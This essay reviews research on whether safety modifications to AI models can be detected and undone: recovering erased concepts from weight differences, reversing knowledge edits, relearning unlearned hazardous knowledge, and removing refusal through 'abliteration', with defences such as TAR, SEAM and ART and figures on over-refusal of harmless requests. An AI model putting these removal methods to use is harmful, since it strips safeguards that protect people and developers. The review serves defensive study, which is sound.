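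The methods whose erasures TRACER identified correctly include AdvUnlearn, STEREO and Meta-Unlearning, which were designed to resist attempts to restore the erased concept. Making an erasure hard to reverse evidently does not hide what was erased, so developers have to test for each separately.

An outsider could instead generate images of every candidate with both models and look for concepts that deteriorated. This is slow, and erasing one concept often affects related ones. When Deng and colleagues told each method how many concepts to look for, image comparison found 82% of single objects erased by ESD, but only 16% of the targets when ESD had erased five. TRACER found all of them in seconds. On image models, it was 150 to 137,000 times faster than image comparison and a second alternative, and on video models it was 133 to 20,000 times faster.

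The most important gap in the evidence is that Deng and colleagues did not test facial identities, although protecting individuals' privacy was their motivating example. In preliminary checks, the available erasure methods also damaged unrelated content, so the weight changes no longer reflected a selective erasure. TRACER may still work on faces, but its near-perfect scores for objects and styles do not establish that.

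### Is it the regular structure that gives an edit away?

Knowledge edits are among the best understood safety modifications. A developer can write one as a single equation and predict exactly what it does to a given key. Hase and colleagues found that tracing where a fact is stored does not predict where an edit will work, so some of the mechanism remains unclear. Still, a developer who makes a ROME edit knows far more about the change than one who swaps layers.

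An edit's subject can be exposed even when developers understand how the edit works. The equation that specifies the edit can also be used to recover the key, and Sun and colleagues use it to prove that their attack succeeds under stated assumptions. This counts against the claim that modifications are easy to find because their developers don't understand them.

Earlier work on linear regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are among the easiest models to understand, points the same way. Removing one data point from a linear regression shifts the coefficients in a direction set by that point's features, after a correction for the statistics of the other data. The algebra is nearly the same as for a ROME edit. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) used this shift to reconstruct the deleted point almost perfectly. *Deletion Inference,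 Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) had already shown that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored example, can completely reveal a deleted example to someone who queries it before and after the deletion.

Irregular changes can also disclose their targets. ESD fine-tunes an image model instead of calculating the change directly from an equation, and TRACER still identified most of ESD's erasures. *TRACE* (2026), which is unrelated to TRACER, reports a similar result for language models that unlearned texts through further training. Each token has its own row of numbers in the model's first matrix, and the rows that changed reveal which tokens the removed texts contained. The attack then assembles these tokens into passages that are likely under the old model but not the new one.

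This method requires both versions of the model but no list of candidate texts. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, it fully reconstructed 90% to 96% of the removed samples from Llama 2 7B, depending on the unlearning method, and 65% to 71% from Qwen2.5 3B. The experimenters had first fine-tuned the models on the benchmark, so the models had probably memorised these texts more firmly than most training data.

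Regular structure seems to make identification easier. Deng and colleagues tried three simplified versions of TRACER on models with five erased concepts. Each version found fewer targets after ESD than after three methods that compute their edits directly. This evidence is suggestive at best, because ESD was the only fine-tuning method in the comparison.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) consider the weight differences from ordinary fine-tuning generally uninterpretable, so they trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes (*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*). *Diff Mining* (2026) compares predictions rather than the weights, looking for tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts more strongly than its base on general text. Neither method requires knowing in advance what the fine-tuning taught. Even if simple algebra cannot explain an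 irregular change, other kinds of comparison may therefore do so.

Wu and Pang (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, studied models retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. They could still extract some of that data by using the original model to guide the retrained one. The retrained model contains no edit, so the disclosure must come from having both versions.

### What does an outsider with the original model gain?

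Most of the attacks above require the original model, which still has the erased content, so an outsider who has that model might seem to gain nothing from studying the edit.

Deng and colleagues point out that the list of targets is itself information. There are about eight trillion ways to choose five names from a vocabulary of 1,000, but an attacker can use the weight difference to identify the right set in seconds. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that searching a language model's billions of parameters for sensitive facts is impractical unless the attacker knows where to look.

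How much this matters depends on the secret. If a developer announces that it has removed sexual images or knowledge of dangerous pathogens, an outsider who confirms the general category learns nothing new. The reply is then largely right, and the main concern is whether someone can restore the content. But the reply fails if the targets are private individuals or the parties to a confidential settlement, because their names may be the most sensitive thing in the release.

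A developer can prevent a direct comparison by making the edit before the first release and keeping the unedited weights private. This works whether or not the developer can explain the edit, as long as outsiders cannot reconstruct the original weights from other published versions. Someone editing a model that is already public does not have this option.

Keeping the original model private may also not be enough if the edited model responds oddly to mentions of the target. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, had neither the original model nor any weights. They took questions the developer had not tried to remove, used them to build new questions about many possible subjects, and looked for unusual refusals in the replies. When the model had been made to forget one person or one pair of related entities, the attack found the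 target in every run, across three models, three unlearning methods and three benchmarks.

The setting favoured the attacker, because the forgotten subjects also appeared in the remaining data and there were only 24 to 223 candidate entities to search. But suppressing the answers more thoroughly did not stop the attack. On one benchmark, the unlearning method NPO left no measurable overlap between the models' replies and the forgotten answers, yet Au and colleagues still recovered 96% of the forgotten questions. They give the example of a clinical assistant trained not to link a patient with HIV treatment, whose conspicuous refusal to discuss the link could disclose it.

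## Can erased knowledge be restored, and does it matter how it was erased?

An outsider who knows what a developer erased may try to restore it. Success depends largely on whether the erasure removed the knowledge or only suppressed it, and the two are easy to confuse. A model that recites the missing facts after being retrained on them may simply have learned them again. Suppression is more likely if the knowledge returns without training on those facts, or if the model relearns them much faster than one that never had the knowledge.

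*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes the second comparison, using Llama 2 and TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. After three common methods had erased the answers, models quickly regained them when the experimenters retrained them on the erased material. A new method, DareU, slowed the recovery. A model originally trained without the material resisted learning it even more, which suggests that even DareU had left some of the knowledge in place.

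### Reversing a knowledge edit without the original weights

An outsider who has the original model has little reason to undo a knowledge edit, so the more important case is an outsider who has only the edited model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies how to reverse edits in this case, as a defence against people who plant false facts in published models. The same method could reverse a developer's safety edit.

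It relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one components ordered by size. Suppose a matrix has 3, 2, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that each diagonal entry is one component. An edit adds 9 to the last entry, which becomes 10 and is now the largest component. An outsider who never saw the original matrix can remove the edit by deleting that component, but the last entry is then 0 instead of the original 1. If the edit had added only 1.5, the last entry would be 2.5 and rank second. To reach it, the outsider would also have to delete the 3, which the edit did not change.

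Youssef and colleagues expected edits to be large because a change to one matrix has to override everything else the model has stored about the subject. This was clearest in GPT2-XL, the oldest model, where the largest component of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98). The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, where the edit was spread over several of the top components.

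They then deleted between one and 15 of the largest components from each of 310 copies of the model, each containing one ROME edit. The table counts an edit as reversed if the model's next token matched the original model's.

| Model | Reversed by deleting one component | Best result (components deleted) | Edits still in force at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (11) | 1.3% |
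| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (14) | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (15) | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (13) | 26.1% |

The last two columns do not add up to 100% because deleting an edit does not always bring back the old answer. The original Llama model continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets". After an edit to "soccer" was reversed, the model continued with "for the New York Jets". Some edits also survived reversal. For example, Qwen2.5 still attributed the BMW 5 Series to Nissan.

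Youssef and colleagues needed the original model's answers to identify the best number of components to delete, and an outsider would have to guess. A bad guess would matter little on GPT2-XL, where deleting any number from one to 15 reversed at least 87% of edits, but it would matter a lot on Llama 3 8B. Guessing too high seems fairly safe, since deleting 15 components did not measurably harm Llama 3 8B on six language tests.

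An outsider may also be able to tell whether a matrix has been edited. Deleting different numbers of components from a matrix in GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations of unrelated Wikipedia passages if the matrix had been edited and 1.37 if it had not. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 8B (1.84 against 1.36).

Youssef and colleagues also developed EditScope, which complements the attacks that recover an edit's subject. It retrains other weights in the model until the model outputs the new answer contained in an edited matrix. Across the four models, EditScope recovered the new answer for 91% to 99% of ROME edits, and for at least 87% when the edits concerned kinds of fact absent from its training. But its training used 600 edits of the same original model, so an outsider without that model would need a substitute for those examples.

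### What different edits have in common

Deleting components works without knowledge of which fact changed, which suggests that different edits rely on the same mechanism. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a single mask for each model and editing method. Each mask set between 4.5% and 15.3% of the edited matrix's entries to zero. When applied to edits not used in training, the masks made the old answer more likely than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, across three models and both ROME and MEMIT. Without a mask, the old answer was more likely in at most 7.2% of cases.

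Holmov and colleagues traced the effect to attention. An edited matrix adds an unusually strong signal to the residual stream, and later layers attend to it so heavily that it drowns out the original fact, which remains elsewhere in the model. When the researchers applied the mask before editing, the success rate of edits fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits seem to depend on this mechanism.

The mask is more useful as evidence about how edits work than as a practical attack, because training it required the original model. It also casts some doubt on the idea that knowledge edits are well understood, since a developer can know the equation for an edit without knowing that the edit leaves the old fact in place. This gives some support to the claim that better understanding would have prevented a reversal, because a developer who knew how the edit worked would not have relied on it to remove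 anything.

Deleting whole components or applying a mask tends to undo every edit, including useful corrections. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reverse chosen edits by weakening individual entries within the largest components. This selective method requires a list of the edited facts to reverse, but not the original model, and it works when the number of edits is moderate. In one test on GPT2-XL, it preserved 74% of the edits meant to stay, while deleting the top components preserved 21%.

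### How unrelated training can bring knowledge back

Erasing a whole concept usually takes a messier change than replacing one fact, and in a large model it is hard to see what remains. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* by using two-layer networks small enough for a person to read the weights directly. Each network was trained on lists of on/off inputs to output "yes" if every input in at least one of several groups was on. One group might be inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15, and another inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9. After training, each group is visible in the first layer as a set of large positive weights.

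Kodama and colleagues treated each group as a concept and used three methods to erase a target group. Gradient ascent trains the network to get the target group wrong. The task-vector method subtracts a task vector for the target. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data that excludes the target.

They then retrained the networks on different data. A network counted as recovered if it again detected the target group at least 80% of the time. The table shows how often networks recovered within 60 passes through the data, with the median number of passes in brackets.

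| Erasure method | Retrained on the target only | Retrained on all groups | Retrained on other groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% (7) | 100% (9) | 46% (37) |
| Task vector | 100% (10) | 100% (10) | 83% (14) |
| Distillation | 100% (17) | 0% | 0% |

The last column is the most informative because that training never included the erased group, yet the group came back. The weights help to explain why. After gradient ascent or task-vector erasure, the weights for the erased group still pointed in almost exactly their original direction, and retraining moved them almost entirely along the line between the erased network and the original one. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the groups share some features, so training on the remaining groups restores those features and, with them, the erased group.

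Distillation left no trace of the old pattern. However, the distilled network also failed to learn the target when the retraining data included it alongside the other groups, so some of its resistance to retraining may come from a general difficulty in learning anything new.

These networks are tiny, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to large models. But the results show that an erasure can be shallow even when a person can read every weight in the network. Reading the weights would still have exposed the problem before anyone tried to retrain the networks.

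### Reviving concepts in image models

Image generators allow a more direct comparison of neat and diffuse erasures. UCE, unlike ESD, is a closed-form edit, which calculates the new weights from an equation without fine-tuning. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) audited 31 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with one concept erased.

Stable Diffusion generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Zhu's audit slightly alters these steps and searches for the smallest total change that makes the erased concept reappear, according to two independent image detectors. The audit changes no weights and adds no training data, so if a concept reappears, the model must still have been able to generate it.

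The audit revived the concept in all eight UCE models that Zhu checked with both detectors, but in only two of the five ESD models. Five of the UCE models had the same concepts erased as the ESD models, so the fairest comparison is five out of five against two out of five, a difference of just three models. ESD also did better on the size of the nudge, with a median of 210 compared with 116 for UCE.

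Another 13 of the audited models used Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each image away from a concept during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. When Zhu explicitly asked for nudity, 85.5% of the images contained it, nearly as many as the 88.2% from the unmodified model. This method only suppresses the concept, and an outsider with the weights could generate images without the steering.

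UCE's erasures may have been easy to undo because they were incomplete, rather than because UCE edits the model without training. RECE uses the same kind of closed-form equation but applies it repeatedly, each time searching for inputs that still produce the concept and removing those too. Zhu's audit revived only one of three objects erased with RECE, compared with all three for UCE. On the explicit prompts, RECE let through nudity in 1.4% of images, compared with 16.4% for UCE and 9.8% for ESD, which uses fine-tuning.

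Retraining is a harsher test. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, started with six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that no longer produced images in Van Gogh's style. For each version, they trained a small adapter on 2,000 Van Gogh-style images generated by the original model, without changing the version's own weights.

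Before the retraining, the paper's own method, CeFlune, kept the style out of 99% of images. That rate fell to 6.5% halfway through and to zero by the end. ESD, UCE and two other methods finished between 1.5% and 18.5%. Only AdvUnlearn, which was designed to resist such attempts, held up reasonably well, falling from 92% to 72.5%.

So fine-tuning did not protect ESD against retraining. AdvUnlearn's result is encouraging, but it comes from one artistic style and one kind of retraining. AdvUnlearn also changes the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers, while the adapter added in retraining sat in the network that produces the image. AdvUnlearn may therefore have held up partly because the retraining left the text encoder unchanged.

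In *LURE*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored several concepts at once, using only three example images for each. They first used each of three closed-form methods to erase four objects together. The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the requested object, as a range across the four objects.

| Erasure method | After erasure | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0–0.2% | 92–100% |
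| RECE | 0% | 80–99% |
| SPEED | 0.6–42% | 96–100% |

The original model scored between 95% and 100%. RECE did somewhat better than the other two, but its resistance to Zhu's nudges did not carry over to retraining. The LURE experiments did not include a fine-tuned erasure, so they cannot show that closed-form edits are especially weak. They also did not include a model that had never been trained on the objects, which would have shown how much a model learns from the three images alone.

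### Relearning in language models

Researchers have found similar recoveries in language models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a retraining test on 11 erased versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge. Retraining raised accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions by 27 percentage points in the version erased with RMU and by 30 points in the version erased with a variant, Adaptive RMU. Some other versions recovered little, but only because the erasure had already wrecked their general behaviour, so low recovery alone does not show that a model is robust.

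A good score before retraining doesn't guarantee that knowledge will stay erased either. *BLADE* (2026) describes a low-rank erasure method that had the best overall score of eight methods on one part of the TOFU benchmark, with a method called PDU second. Both did worse after the experimenters retrained the models on the forgotten material.

Suslik and colleagues propose one reason erased knowledge returns so easily. Most erasure methods for language models change the MLP layers, but some knowledge is already in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. The embedding for "Hogwarts" may still carry a link to Harry Potter after erasure has changed every MLP layer.

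The EMBER method writes each embedding as a sum of features shared with related tokens, then subtracts the features tied to the erased concept. Suppose the embedding for "Hogwarts" is (3, 2), where the first number represents wizardry and the second represents schools. Subtracting the wizardry feature leaves (0, 2). EMBER changes the embeddings of very few tokens, at most 174 per concept in Llama 3.1 8B.

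To test whether the erased knowledge could be restored, Suslik and colleagues retrained the models on a small set of paragraphs about each erased concept, following a test that Deeb and Roger introduced in 2024. The table gives average accuracy on the study's multiple-choice questions, on which the original model scored 84.4% and guessing would give 25%. RMU and CRISP fine-tune the model, while SNMF removes selected directions from the MLP weights without fine-tuning.

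| Erasure of Llama 3.1 8B | After erasure | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU is the clearest example of erased knowledge being restored. After erasure, the model scored no better than guessing, but retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. Adding EMBER barely changed the score before retraining but lowered it by 23 points afterwards.

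Suslik and colleagues conclude that edits aimed at specific locations resist relearning better than fine-tuning does. The comparison between UCE and ESD suggests the opposite. Their strongest evidence is the last row, where retraining restored only about six points. But EMBER also helped both fine-tuning methods a great deal, so the benefit may come largely from covering a place that the other methods had missed. The combination also lowered accuracy on related topics that should have survived, from 92.4% to 76.4%, and general knowledge, as measured by the MMLU benchmark, from 65.0% to 60.4%.

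### Are neat edits easier to undo?

Several of these results fit the idea that a neat, explainable edit is easier to undo than a diffuse one. ROME edits stand out among the largest components of a matrix, and Zhu's audit revived UCE erasures more often than ESD ones. But a neat edit may follow an equation, touch few weights, have low rank or be unusually strong. These properties usually occur together, and any of them could be what makes the edit easier to undo.

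UCE and ESD differ in nearly all of these ways. When Li, Liu and colleagues erased parachutes, UCE changed 1.8% of the model's parameters in 1.4 seconds, while ESD changed 76% in about three and a half hours. ESD may also erase more thoroughly. Zhu found that it altered unrelated images slightly more than UCE did, which may be a side effect of the more thorough erasure.

The number of weights changed is a poor guide by itself. AdvUnlearn, which survived retraining best, changed only 0.66% of the parameters, far fewer than ESD. CeFlune changed about 1% and lost everything. (These shares come from the parachute erasures and the retraining results from the Van Gogh ones, so the match is approximate.)

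A stronger change can be easier or harder to reverse. Strength makes a knowledge edit stand out, and reversal was least successful on Qwen2.5, where the edit was less concentrated in the top component than in the GPT models. In an erasure, a stronger change may remove more of the underlying knowledge, or it may only damage the model. A fair test would compare erasures that produced equal forgetting. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) does this for a method that targets the minor components of a model's internal representations. At nearly the same level of forgetting and similar general performance, the model relearned less on two datasets when the method was added. This fits the idea that changes confined to the dominant components are easier to reverse, though the paper compares versions of one approach rather than concentrated and diffuse erasures in general.

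The results seem to depend more on how thoroughly a method removes a concept than on how neatly it does so. RECE improved on UCE by removing further routes to the same concept, and EMBER improved on three different methods by including the embeddings. Distillation went furthest by building a new network without the target knowledge, much as filtering the training data would. Developers need some understanding to find the places they have missed, so a lack of it may still contribute to the problem. But none of these experiments compared developers who understood a change with developers who did not.

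## Why is refusal so easy to remove from published models?

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Unlike concept erasure, it doesn't try to remove the knowledge needed to answer them, so that knowledge stays in the weights and an outsider only needs to stop the refusals. In many published models, removing a single direction from the activations is enough, a technique practitioners call "abliteration".

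### How researchers found the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues described the direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the direction as the difference between the average activations on harmful requests and the average on harmless ones.

Any two sets of requests that differ in topic or wording will have different average activations, so the difference proves little by itself. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran two causal tests. First they gave the models 100 harmful instructions, with and without the direction removed from the activations at every layer. The unaltered models refused nearly all of the instructions, while the altered models refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Then they added the direction to the activations on harmless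 instructions, and the models began to refuse those. Together, the tests show that refusal depends on the direction and that adding it is enough to cause refusal.

Removing refusal does little other damage to a model. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main exception among ability tests is TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 and Llama 3 8B's from 52.8 to 48.7.

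Refusal training specifies which requests a model should decline, but nobody designed how the model represents that decision. Developers trained the behavior without knowing how it worked, and researchers discovered the refusal direction only by examining finished models.

It is still unclear why training produces such a compact refusal mechanism. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) suggests that if safety training mainly teaches a model to use refusal phrases, harmful prompts may line up along a single axis. Two earlier findings that Young (2026) reviews in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* fit the idea that refusal training adds a small switch to a largely unchanged model. In the first, a common form of preference training left a model's ability to produce toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. In the second, safety fine-tuning diverted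 unsafe inputs by making only a minimal change to the MLP weights. Neither finding shows that the switch has to be a single direction.

### Why one direction is fragile

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first measures how harmful a request looks, the second represents its topic, and the model refuses whenever the first is above 2. It refuses a request at (3, 5) and answers one at (1, 4). The refusal direction is *r* = (1, 0), and removing it from an activation *x* gives

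x′ = x − (x · r) r

This turns (3, 5) into (0, 5). The first number is now zero for every request, so the model never refuses. The second number, which represents what the request is about, hasn't changed, so the model can still answer it. Adding (2, 0) to the harmless request gives (3, 4), which the model refuses.

The behaviour is fragile because refusal depends entirely on one number, which the model uses for little else. If the model had also used that number to represent chemistry, removing it would have made the model worse at chemistry. Removal still has a small side effect in the toy model, where it changes the first number for harmless requests from 1 to 0. Young describes a similar offset in real models, where the estimated direction also contains part of the average harmless activation.

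Developers can help protect a layer swap or a knowledge edit by withholding earlier versions of the model. This does not protect refusal, because an outsider can compute the refusal direction from the released model alone.

The weakness persists in a much larger model with a different architecture. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, tested GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. Removing one direction lowered refusal by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests, with no detected loss of ability. Removing a random direction at right angles to it had no effect, so the drop in refusal was not a general result of altering the model.

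However, the model still refused some requests about violence, sexual content and hate, even after Shi and colleagues computed further directions from such requests and removed up to 12 at once. Most of this model's refusals depend on a single direction, but the rest may depend on something that removing a handful of directions does not affect.

### One direction, a cone or several?

Researchers dispute whether refusal has a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation, instead of comparing averages, to search for directions that increased refusal when added, stopped refusal when removed, and left answers to harmless requests unchanged. The directions they found lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than the difference between averages did.

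They also found cones of directions that control refusal. A cone consists of every combination of a few basic directions that uses no negative weights. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (1, 1) and (2, 1) but not (1, −1). Adding any direction in a refusal cone increases refusal, and removing it prevents refusal.

Whether a model with many refusal directions still refuses after losing one depends on how it combines them. For example, a model might represent each request with two numbers, one for each direction, and refuse when they add up to more than 3. It refuses a harmful request at (2, 2) and answers a harmless one at (1, 1). Setting either number to zero for the harmful request leaves a total of 2, so the model answers. Adding 2 to either number for the harmless request makes the model refuse. Both directions control refusal, but neither is a backup for the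 other. They would be backups under a different rule, such as refusing when either number is above 1.5.

Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for independent directions, meaning that removing either one leaves the other's signal unchanged throughout the model. Directions at right angles can fail this test, because removing one at an early layer can change the signal along another at a later layer. They found several directions that passed, and conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. But the numbers in the toy model are independent in the same sense, since removing one doesn't alter the other, so independence alone does not make refusal harder to remove.

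Another possibility is that different kinds of refusal have their own directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular.

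Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. Each made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in about the same proportion. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into smaller features and found a core set shared by many kinds of refusal, along with more specialised features that shaped the style. This would explain how directions can look different but have nearly the same effect on how often the model refuses.

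Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests, on a test built so that the unaltered models refused half. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed every kind of refusal.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between safety refusals and other refusals. They found that using more than one direction gave no further control over safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, although different methods of computing that direction gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. They also instructed the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Five directions were not enough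 to control these refusals reliably.

So these studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Refusal as a whole has a complicated structure, but one well-chosen direction is often enough to switch off the refusals that matter for safety. That direction doesn't necessarily account for everything related to safety, though. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined vectors added to a model's activations to change some other behaviour, which can also make the model easier or harder to attack. Deleting the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced this side effect in every Qwen model tested but did not eliminate it.

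### Does strengthening the direction make it a plainer target?

Some developers use the refusal direction to make models safer. The rank-one edit by Abu Shairah and colleagues pushes a model's outputs along this direction, and it works well against harmful prompts. It raised Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate on harmful requests from 81.3% to 99.5%. On prompts designed to defeat refusal, it cut the attack success rate against Qwen2.5 7B from 90.7% to 36.7%. The side effects were usually small, though the share of harmless requests that the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, answered fell from 98.6% to 91.4%.

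The edit can also restore refusals in models that others have fine-tuned to ignore safety. The refusal signal in these models was too weak to measure, so Abu Shairah and colleagues first told them to reject harmful requests, computed the direction with that instruction in place, and then removed the instruction. In one such model, based on Qwen2.5 3B, the edit raised the share of safe responses from 50% to 86%. When the researchers computed the direction without the instruction, only 33.6% of responses were safe, presumably because the direction they found had little to do with refusal.

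The edit makes the safety direction *s* easier to find in the weights. Every output of the added matrix is a multiple of *s*, so an outsider who has the original model can find *s* by subtracting the original weights from the edited ones. But this saves them little work, since they can compute a refusal direction without the subtraction.

A more serious weakness is that removing the direction also removes the edit. Removing *s* from everything a matrix *W* writes gives W − s sᵀW. If *s* has length one, then sᵀs = 1, and the strengthened matrix W′ gives exactly the same result:

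W′ − s sᵀW′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ − s sᵀW − α s w̄ᵀ = W − s sᵀW

In the earlier toy example, the edit turned an output of (2, 2) into (2.2, 2), and setting the first number to zero in either gives (0, 2). Raising α would not help, because the removal cancels the addition however large it is. In practice, an outsider's estimate of the direction would differ slightly from *s*, so a little of the addition would remain.

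The same algebra should apply to the conditional edit by Chhabra and colleagues, which is more selective about which inputs trigger the push but still pushes along the refusal direction. Neither result contradicts the reported benefits, since people who can only write prompts cannot remove a direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested their edit against such prompts in their main experiments and present it as a supplement to other safeguards.

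Like knowledge edits, these edits are hard to reconcile with the claim that opacity is the problem. Their developers chose the direction deliberately, but the edits are still easy to remove because they strengthen a signal that outsiders already know how to find.

### Safeguards built against fine-tuning

Other developers have tried to make refusal survive changes to the weights, but most of their safeguards target fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two of them, TAR and SEAM, against direction removal. TAR repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's general abilities.

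Both safeguards are designed to stop attackers who train the model. Direction removal involves no training, so it does not trigger SEAM's trap, and TAR does not simulate it. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from the BeaverTails benchmark that Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully.

| Safeguard | Unaltered model | Any of 96 edits succeeds | One edit chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
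| Ordinary refusal training | 13 | 85 | – |
| SEAM | 2 | 73 | 58 |
| TAR | 5 | 26 | 6 |

The middle column shows the results for a persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently altered versions of each model and counted a request as successful if any version gave a harmful answer. The last column shows the results for only the version that did best on a separate set of requests. By this measure, SEAM still failed more than half the time, but TAR looks much better, because the best single edit raised its rate of harmful answers by only one percentage point.

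TAR's resistance came with a large loss of general ability. The model scored 47.4% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the model with ordinary refusal training and 63.0% for SEAM. Some of the resistance may therefore come from the model giving fewer usable answers of any kind. Kuo and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the TAR model's activations separate harmful from harmless requests more clearly.

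SEAM did even worse on two other benchmarks, with attack success rates of 96% and 93%. The results for TAR are harder to interpret because the paper gives two HarmBench rates, 33% in one table and 77% in another, for what it describes as the same search. The rate before any alteration was 29%.

Kuo and colleagues argue that these safeguards fail because they leave harmful knowledge in the weights. Their proposed repair, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), also leaves that knowledge in place, but it trains the model against the attack. During training, ART computes the refusal direction, removes it from a temporary copy of the model, and measures how readily the altered copy produces harmful text. It then adjusts the real model to make such text less likely. The table shows the effect on Gemma 3 1B, again counting an attack as successful if any altered version gave a harmful answer.

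| Safeguard | Attack success without ART | With ART | Harmless requests refused without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 93% | 49% | 0% | 11% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 3% | 9% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 13.5% | 5% |

ART helped in every case, but about half or more of the harmful requests still succeeded. Two of the three models also refused more harmless requests, while the TAR model refused fewer.

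On Llama 3.1 8B, where Kuo and colleagues used a different automated judge, ART reduced the success rate of direction removal from 99% to 65%. It did nothing against harmful fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.8% of the time with ART and 76.6% without. When ART was combined with TAR, direction removal still succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. So each method mainly protects against the attack it was trained on.

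An adaptive attacker would probably do better than these figures suggest, because the tests used the same kind of removal that ART trains against. ART is one of the defences that use the refusal direction in training, while others try to hide that direction. Young recommends testing defences built around the direction against methods that don't rely on estimating it.

### Are newer models harder to alter?

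The developer of one such method has claimed that direction removal increasingly fails on recent models, which could mean that safety training has become harder to remove. Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model. The models in four pairs had between 22 and 32 billion parameters, and the fifth pair consisted of smaller Qwen models.

Young altered each model with three or four methods that first estimate a refusal direction, and with one that instead optimises the weights until the model's internal outputs on harmful requests resemble those on harmless ones. All the methods had a similar search budget and a limit on how much they could change the model's responses to harmless prompts. An automated judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, so a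 positive number after removal means the newer model was harder to alter.

| Older and newer model | Before removal | After direction-based removal (average) | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
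| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Removal did not become uniformly harder. The OLMo pair showed the clearest increase in resistance. Before removal, both models refused about 84% of the harmful prompts. After direction-based removal, the older model refused between 4% and 34%, depending on the method, and the newer one between 42% and 68%. But the optimisation method reduced the newer model's refusals to 11%, so its added resistance applied only to direction-based methods.

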